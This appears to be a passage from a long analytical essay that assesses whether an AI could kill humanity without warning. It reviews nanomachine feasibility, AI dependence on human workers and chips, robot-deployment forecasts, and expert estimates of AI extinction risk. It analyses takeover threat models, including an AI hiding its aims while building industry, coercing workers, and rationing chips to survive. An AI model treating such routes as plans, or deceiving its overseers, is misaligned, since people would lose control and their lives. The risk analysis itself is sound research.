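The same fraction of today's world population would be roughly a million people. The Observatory argues that after taking control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might need even less force if it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to do what it wanted.

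One surrender is a poor basis for a general ratio. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with an army that could occupy it, and its bombing of Britain over the following year killed more than 40,000 civilians without forcing a surrender. People might also resist an AI longer than a human enemy if they thought it meant to kill them all. But the argument would hold even if 5% of humanity had to die before the rest gave in, because killing 5% would still be far easier than killing 99.99996%.

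The same reader objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had studied ways of killing everyone, not ways of gaining power. This is true, and it matters especially for the silent killer scenario, because the Observatory makes extinction look more achievable by giving up the claim that everyone dies at once. An AI that already ruled the world could take a century to kill everyone, because nobody could stop it. But people would know that they had lost control, so what followed would not come without warning.

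An AI needs to kill everyone at once only if it is not yet in control and expects people to fight back. But an AI in that position is also the least able to do it, because it has no open access to factories, armies or remote settlements. An AI that had already taken control could kill everyone much more easily, but it might have little reason to, since letting people live would take few resources.

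### Could microscopic machines do it?

A weapon that was already everywhere would reach even people in remote communities, so the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's best-known illustration are central to the idea of simultaneous death. He called them "diamondoid bacteria". A computational physicist who writes as titotal could not find any use of that phrase before a September 2021 tweet.

There was real research behind the phrase, however. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by titotal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a group that set out in the early 2000s to build factories too small to see. These would assemble objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves, so one factory would soon become a vast number. The group planned to finish three of the project's four stages by 2023 and have factories on the market by 2030.

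Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. Their simulations suggested that the tools would tend to stick to one another, and that a tool might pull away the atoms it was meant to leave in place. titotal compares the job to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then tearing it free. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurred images of its surface and switched to silicon. The project faded away in the early 2010s without placing even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

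titotal guessed that factories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Enthusiasts have been far too optimistic before, and in 1999 Yudkowsky himself expected the technology by 2010.

A reader replied that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, not the pace of human research. The reader put the chance of some extremely powerful self-copying factory at about 50%, but the chance of one built from diamond-like material at about 5%. titotal was more than 95% sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle, but doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate or could build it so quickly.

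They disagreed mostly about experiments. A superintelligence would have plenty of ideas, but someone would still have to prepare samples, run tests and work out why tests failed. People would do this work at human speed, and machines could do it only after people had built an automated laboratory. The reader thought building one might take no more than a couple of years if the AIs had "an obedient human nation of servants". The reader also accepted that the work would probably be much harder to do in secret, which is a large concession because the silent killer scenario requires secrecy.

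Yudkowsky replied briefly that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry about one particular kind of chemistry. titotal objected that the new name distinguished nothing, since all living bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the ordinary strong bonds between atoms. Answering a later critique, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky said that flesh contains some of the same bonds as diamond but is only as strong as its weakest links. He compared it to steel beams held together with sticky tape, which are as weak as the tape. titotal thought weak bonds are often an advantage, because a machine that assembles things also has to let go of them.

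Yudkowsky is right that machines tougher than bacteria may be possible, even though evolution didn't produce them. The main difficulty for his scenario is that the AI would have to invent the machines, test them and make them in enormous numbers before anyone noticed. Nobody has shown that this could happen in a few years. The forecast of 60 years is weak evidence against it, since titotal assumed no great acceleration in research. The slow pace of experiments is better evidence. For now the machines are only a possibility that nobody can rule out, so they are a poor lower bound on what an AI could do.

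In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI builds robot factories before it develops microscopic machines. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in a review on his blog that a large part of him "still screams out that there must be practical bottlenecks" that the story leaves out. Building factories first is more plausible than going straight from the internet to microscopic machines, but it means the AI needs a good deal of ordinary industry first.

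### An AI that killed its own workforce

Even if an AI had a weapon that could kill everyone, using it in a society like today's would be "suicide" for the AI, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. AI depends on people to run the power stations and make the spare parts. The specialised chips it runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key firms at each step in different parts of the world. Much of what these firms' engineers know has never been written down, and other organisations have found their expertise difficult to copy.

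AI Impacts considers four objections. First, a superintelligence might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure without trying, and it would be risking its future on untested skills. Second, it could test those skills beforehand, but people would spot a working chip factory or a private power grid much more easily than a deceptive motive. Third, it could persuade or force the experts to help until it had learned their skills, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries. Fourth, it might not care about its own survival, but in that case it probably has no long-term goals, and so lacks the usual reason to gather resources and remove people.

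Readers found weaknesses in this argument when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One said that an AI able to kill everyone instantly would surely have made itself independent already, since such a good planner would not overlook its own power supply. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI would kill itself by mistake, but the reader also concedes AI Impacts' main point, that the AI has to become independent first. Another reader expected that the quickest way for the AI to become independent would involve keeping some people alive, possibly for generations.

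A different critic complained that AI Impacts had not seriously tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The supply of chips shows why this is a fair criticism. Suppose an AI had a million spare chips that kept well in storage, ran only 10,000 at a time and replaced them every six years:

(1,000,000 / 10,000) × 6 = 600 years

An AI that shrank to a tiny fraction of its former size could therefore put off the chip problem for centuries. It would still need electricity, cooling and a physical means of replacing chips. Power and repairs are thus more urgent obstacles than chip factories, and an AI could survive for a while without being able to grow.

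The other gap in the argument is that an AI might act carelessly. One LessWrong reader imagined a disaster more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war, in which a fairly weak AI plays the villain without thinking through the consequences and does enormous harm. Later it needs maintenance and calls for help, but nobody answers. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with its victims. But RAND's reasoning suggests that such an AI would probably fail to kill everyone, because it would lose power before it reached isolated survivors. The climate scenario is a possible exception, since the gases would keep warming the planet after the AI stopped working, but the warming would take years and people would see it happening.

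### How close machines are to managing alone

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a way to define when AI Impacts' argument stops working, which is when a "self-sufficient AI population" exists. This is a set of AIs, along with all the chips, robots, mines and power stations they use, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra stresses that the AIs would need the equipment in place as well as the ability to run it. An AI that knew how to run a power station with robots still couldn't do so if people had never installed the robots. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

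Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about when AI will no longer need humans. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives less than a 10% chance that this will happen within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's reasons mostly concern the physical limits of robots. Robots can dance, but they have difficulty picking things up without crushing them, because they lack the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Even once there was a good prototype, Lee would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots. He points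 to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't.

Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their poor brains, which AI research is improving quickly. She also expects companies to automate their own supply chains for profit, since chip factories already cannot keep up with demand. Lee asked her to imagine that everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AIs on the workers' knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover the rest by trial and error.

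The robot industry grew quickly in 2026, but mostly in ways that do little to settle this. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reported more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. Another 16,000 followed in the third quarter, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of that quarter's growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues. These shipments are some evidence that factories can build robots, but using robots to entertain visitors does little to show that they can run a factory.

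Far fewer humanoid robots are doing useful work than have been shipped. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Agility Robotics, an American maker that went public in November, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its flagship customer. It also had an order for 1,000 more, so these figures may soon be out of date.

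Larger production lines are starting up. Tesla has begun making its Optimus robot in California and may deliver some to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The Chinese company AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September. It told Global Times that a working prototype, mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026), a view close to Lee's.

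Some rough arithmetic shows why Cotra and Lee can look at the same industry and disagree. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. If the last quarter of 2026 matched the third, makers would ship about 54,000 humanoids that year. If shipments then doubled every year, the total by the end of 2033 would be:

54,000 × (2⁸ − 1) ≈ 13.8 million

That is close to Cotra's figure and within her ten years. But about 6.9 million of those robots would be shipped in 2033 itself. If each one worked for a week and then broke down for good, only about 130,000 would be working at any time. So the trend supports Cotra only if robots also become durable and skilled, and the shipment figures don't measure durability or skill.

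### Building the robots first

An AI that waited until robots could run the economy could kill everyone and survive. The AI in *AI 2027* waits for this reason. Ajeya Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AIs will beat the best human experts at any remote computer task, according to a summary of the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*. These AIs could then use human workers to build the robots that would replace those workers. But mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build, even for someone who knows exactly how, and the AI would have to hide its aims all that time.

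An AI using ordinary robots would have to prepare slowly, and it could not hide the work, because an industry large enough to replace the world's would use too much land, material and electricity. To prepare quickly and in secret, it would need something like Yudkowsky's microscopic machines, which nobody yet knows how to make.

People might watch all this without alarm, as they do in *AI 2027*, but they could measure how much the AIs still needed them. Cotra wants researchers to map every step in keeping today's AIs running, count the people each step requires, and track how that number falls. If it were in the tens of millions, an AI that turned on humanity would need help from a large part of the world's workforce, but if it fell to a few thousand, the AI could manage with a small group it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

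Lee doubts the number could fall that far soon, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do what robots cannot. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the last few workers are essential. Companies might try to keep people in some of these jobs as a safeguard, although each would save money by leaving that to a rival. If Lee is right, companies may not need to try, because for years it will be cheaper to have a machine do 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest.

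## How likely is this scenario compared with the others?

Isolated communities, chips that wear out and clumsy robots all make it less likely that AI will kill everyone without warning, but nobody can turn them directly into a probability. The figures that AI researchers quote in public don't help either, because hardly any of them are for this scenario.

### What the quoted numbers measure

In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" in a post that Axios quoted. The estimate is unusually specific because it gives both an outcome and a deadline, but he did not explain how AI would do it, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). His figure therefore covers a long war or a slow starvation as well as a hidden strike.

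Dario Amodei's estimates sound similar but cover a much broader range of outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A pandemic that killed a billion people would fit either description, and so might a permanent dictatorship.

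Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10–20% means different things in different articles. Axios gave it as the chance that AI causes human extinction. But in an interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton said there was a 10–20% chance that AIs "will take over". If a quarter of takeovers caused extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, Hinton's range would imply a 2.5–5% chance of extinction from AI takeover.

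Hinton called his figure a "wild guess", and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is reporting a gut feeling, according to Axios. He was more confident that the chance of a takeover lies between 1% and 99%, and thought nearly all experts could agree on that. Such agreement is doubtful, since Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%.

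These people had no past cases to count, so they could not calculate the risk as an insurer does. An insurer also soon learns whether an estimate was about right, but nobody can score a single forecast of extinction. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to check the forecast, and if humanity survived, that would not refute a forecast of 10%.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) asked people at AI companies to stop publishing such numbers. He argues that most readers who hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team assume it is an expert estimate like those epidemiologists made during COVID-19, based on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold accepts that a personal probability can help someone compare and revise their beliefs. His objection that Hubinger only graduated in 2019 is weaker, since by Gold's own account nobody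 has a record of predicting AI extinction.

### From p(doom) to a silent killing

A silent killing requires a takeover in which everyone dies, suddenly and after hidden preparation. Its probability is a product of three numbers:

P(silent killing) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given takeover) × P(hidden and sudden, given both)

The word "given" matters. To estimate the last number, a person has to imagine a world in which AI has taken over and everyone has died, and then ask how often it would have happened without warning. With invented values of 10%, 30% and 40%, the result is:

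0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.012, or 1.2%

The next table changes one of these invented values at a time.

| What changes | Takeover | Everyone dies | Hidden and sudden | Silent killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Takeover is likelier | 50% | 30% | 40% | 6% |
| Takeover is unlikely | 2% | 30% | 40% | 0.24% |
| Takeover nearly always kills everyone | 10% | 90% | 40% | 3.6% |
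| Takeover rarely kills everyone | 10% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Most extinctions come without warning | 10% | 30% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Few extinctions come without warning | 10% | 30% | 5% | 0.15% |

A person can have a very high p(doom) and still think this scenario improbable. Suppose a pessimist gives a 90% chance of takeover, a 30% chance that a takeover kills everyone, and a 5% chance that such an extinction comes without warning. Multiplying these gives the scenario a 1.35% chance. Someone who gives takeover only a 10% chance, but agrees with Yudkowsky about how it would go, might use 90% and 80% for the other two numbers and get 7.2%. The person with the lower p(doom) would then think extinction without warning over five times as likely as the pessimist does.

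The difficulty of reaching remote settlements and the AI's need for human workers mostly reduce the second and third numbers. They have little effect on the chance of a takeover, because an AI could gain control without killing anyone.

The formula counts only takeovers, so it leaves out an AI that kills everyone by surprise and then stops working when the power fails. Anyone who finds that case plausible should add a little to the result. The formula also leaves out people who use AI to kill everyone, but that risk belongs in a separate estimate.

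### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the same method at greater length. He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, in short | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, very capable AIs that make plans and understand power | 65% |
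| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| AIs that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some AIs in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%:

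0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for cases that didn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to explain a revision of that size. If each of the first five rose by ten percentage points, the result would be 12%. The first two premises also look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would give about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

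He gives numbers anyway because readers learn little about what he believes from a phrase like "significant risk". A reader who disagrees with 40% can say so and see how much the disagreement matters. This is a good reply to Gold, but it works much better for a chain of premises than for a single figure in a social media post, where readers have no premises to examine.

None of Carlsmith's premises requires anyone to die, so his result is not an estimate of a silent killing. He writes that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, for instance by selling useful goods and services. If his 5% is the chance of a catastrophic takeover, multiplying it by the invented values of 30% and 40% gives a 0.6% chance of a silent killing.

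### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for a mistake he thinks people make when they multiply many probabilities. They are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so the more steps they include, the more their answer comes out too low. Ten steps at 90% each give about 35%, but if each step really has a 99% chance, the answer should be about 90%.

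When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AIs had already done $1 trillion of damage, that would be evidence that governments were slow and safeguards weak, so the next step would be more likely than it seems today. A catastrophe could also skip one of the steps. Carlsmith accepts this last point and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI.

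To check for the other errors, he rewrote the argument with only three premises and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of things going well. He concedes that these are weak tests, because he was by then used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. But he points out that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions.

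The silent killer scenario requires all five of its claims to be true. Another route to disaster would raise the total risk from AI but would not make this scenario more likely. So it is fair to multiply the probabilities of the five claims and get a low number, provided that people don't underestimate the individual probabilities.

Vivid stories can cause the opposite error. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason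 to find the suspension believable.

A story about an AI that escapes, recruits helpers and starts an epidemic may work on readers in the same way. Each detail makes the ending easier to picture but is also one more thing that has to happen. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument, which seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go". He expects such visions of the future to turn out mostly wrong. He also worries that he discusses AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already fear it.

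A person can partly guard against both errors by estimating every path and the total separately, then checking whether they agree. Suppose their p(doom) is 10%, but they give 8% to a silent killing, 5% to a gradual takeover and 4% to misuse. If those paths don't overlap, their combined probability is 17%, so at least one of the numbers has to change.

### What researchers and forecasters said between 2020 and 2023

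Only one of the older surveys asked how the risk divides among different stories. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They told respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely it was that each of these had happened:

- A single hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book.
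- Many AIs that sought influence failed catastrophically, as in Christiano's faster ending.
- AIs pursued goals that were easy to measure, as in his slower one.
- People fought a war that AI had made worse.
- People deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed sharply, and for every scenario at least one of them gave 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

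Half of respondents gave the single hostile AI between 5% and 20% of the risk, and 69% had lowered their estimate of it since entering the field. An AI that kills everyone without warning is a narrower scenario, because the one in the survey did not require secrecy or the death of everyone. A typical respondent would therefore probably have given it less than a tenth of the risk. But they answered before ChatGPT was released and before AI agents had broken into computers.

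In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked several versions of a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the version about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. On another question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

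Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part in the survey, complained that it never specified how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The answers are evidence of how widespread the worry is, but not of how many respondents had in mind an AI that kills everyone without warning.

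Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to a similar question from people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to spend an evening on existential risk are probably more worried than most.

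In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict events, tried a more careful method. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Hadshar, who helped to write up the results. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

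The superforecasters' record of accuracy comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to something that has never happened. The experts' estimates may be biased, since 42% of them had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among members of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers phrased the question differently.

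The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and reported the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that might change their minds, but neither moved far towards the other.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

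The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every few months. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. Their answers, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depended heavily on how quickly AI improves.

| Progress by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
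|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's estimates. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves people less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into acting, which is the same as the dispute over warning shots.

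A silent killing would make up only part of the 10%. A disaster that killed 820 million people would count, and so would one that terrorists caused with an AI's help. The experts thought much smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks.

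In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report estimates that look much more alarming. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts thought that, if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. They gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest chance, at 21.5%.

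The definition of "catastrophic" explains much of the difference. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $160 billion of damage by Carlsmith's figures, would have qualified. LEAP's threshold for deaths is more than 800 times higher than theirs. Saeri and colleagues also stress that their figures summarise what experts believe, not measured frequencies.

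The five most severe risks, according to the experts, are dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. None of these is misalignment alone, though dangerous capabilities could do harm through an AI's own aims as well as through misuse or accident. This fits the view that a hostile AI is one danger among several. But the experts were looking only five years ahead, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2032 could agree with every answer.

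People who work on existential risk full-time give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit for leaders in that field asked how likely extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer was 25% among the 59 people who agreed to share theirs. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that estimates by users of the prediction website Metaculus in March 2026 implied a chance of only about 3% that AI would cause extinction or something close to it by 2100.

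That paper also cites a review that found exposure to the main ideas of AI safety explained part of the disagreement among experts. Those who knew least about these ideas tended to worry least. This could mean that the arguments are convincing, or that people who are already worried seek them out.

Even careful forecasters can misstate what a number measures. LEAP once asked its experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress most closely matched a given scenario. The published report presented their answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

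### Comparison with other hazards

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the dangers that could end civilisation or kill everyone. The resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six threats.

| Threat | How likely | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Good: craters and observations of the sky |
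| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Good that eruptions happen, weaker on their timing and global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near future, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | Natural ones are becoming more likely | Strong for natural diseases, weak for engineered ones |
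| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The chance of a large asteroid strike is about 1 in 100,000 per century. Someone would have to be extremely confident that AI won't kill everyone without warning to rank that scenario as less likely. The invented estimate of 1.2% is 1,200 times higher than the asteroid figure. This comparison shows only how rare large asteroids are, because the 1.2% is based on three guesses, while astronomers counted objects and craters to get their figure.

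Nuclear war is a better comparison because both risks depend on human decisions and estimates of both vary enormously. Governments prepare for nuclear war without agreeing on how likely it is. But they know that the weapons exist and what one does to a city, and they have no comparable knowledge of a hostile superintelligence.

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, as Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

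| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.07% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one, but AI several times more likely to kill everyone. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe is rough, but it suggests that both groups expected about a fifth to a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with well under a tenth of nuclear ones. This agrees with RAND's later finding that nuclear weapons could not plausibly kill everyone. These ratios don't indicate whether an AI would do so suddenly.

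AI may also make the other threats worse, which is the first consequence Willis and colleagues list for it, ahead of humanity losing power. In the LEAP survey, the median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. By that reasoning, a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI system would count towards AI's share, although it would be a different scenario from an AI killing everyone without warning.

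### How much should a small chance count?

With a population of 8.2 billion, a 1.2% chance that AI kills everyone without warning amounts to about 98 million expected deaths. The 1.2% is a guess, but uncertainty alone is not a reason to lower it. If someone thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 7%, the average is about 3.6%, which is higher than the guess. Uncertainty is a reason to discount the danger only if the guess is probably too high, as it would be if vivid stories had inflated it.

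Extinction leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, and Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore want to prevent unlikely but irreversible disasters as well as work on present harms. The risks people tolerate in everyday life are far smaller than those AI researchers discuss. Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Regulators would ground such an aircraft, whatever its benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how much the planner values future generations and on whether people could have most of the growth later at less risk.

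Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans for threats with adequate evidence, and research to reduce uncertainty about the rest. That approach is more sensible for volcanoes than for AI, because AI may become more dangerous during the research and volcanoes will not. They list ways to recover from every other threat, but for AI they write that recovery measures are "not applicable", because the possible paths and outcomes are too uncertain. Prevention therefore matters more for AI than for threats with known recovery measures.

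Priorities also depend on how much of the risk a safeguard can remove. In the invented example, the chance of takeover is 10% and the chance of extinction through takeover is 3%, including 1.2% from a silent killing. A safeguard that only halved the chance of a silent killing would lower the chance of extinction to 2.4%. A second safeguard that made every kind of takeover a fifth less likely would lower it by the same amount, and would also prevent some takeovers that leave survivors. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, most takeovers would be silent killings, so the first safeguard would reduce the risk much more than the second.

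At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Some may have thought that this well-known danger already gets a fair share of the money, and others may have read the question as asking how to divide a fixed budget.
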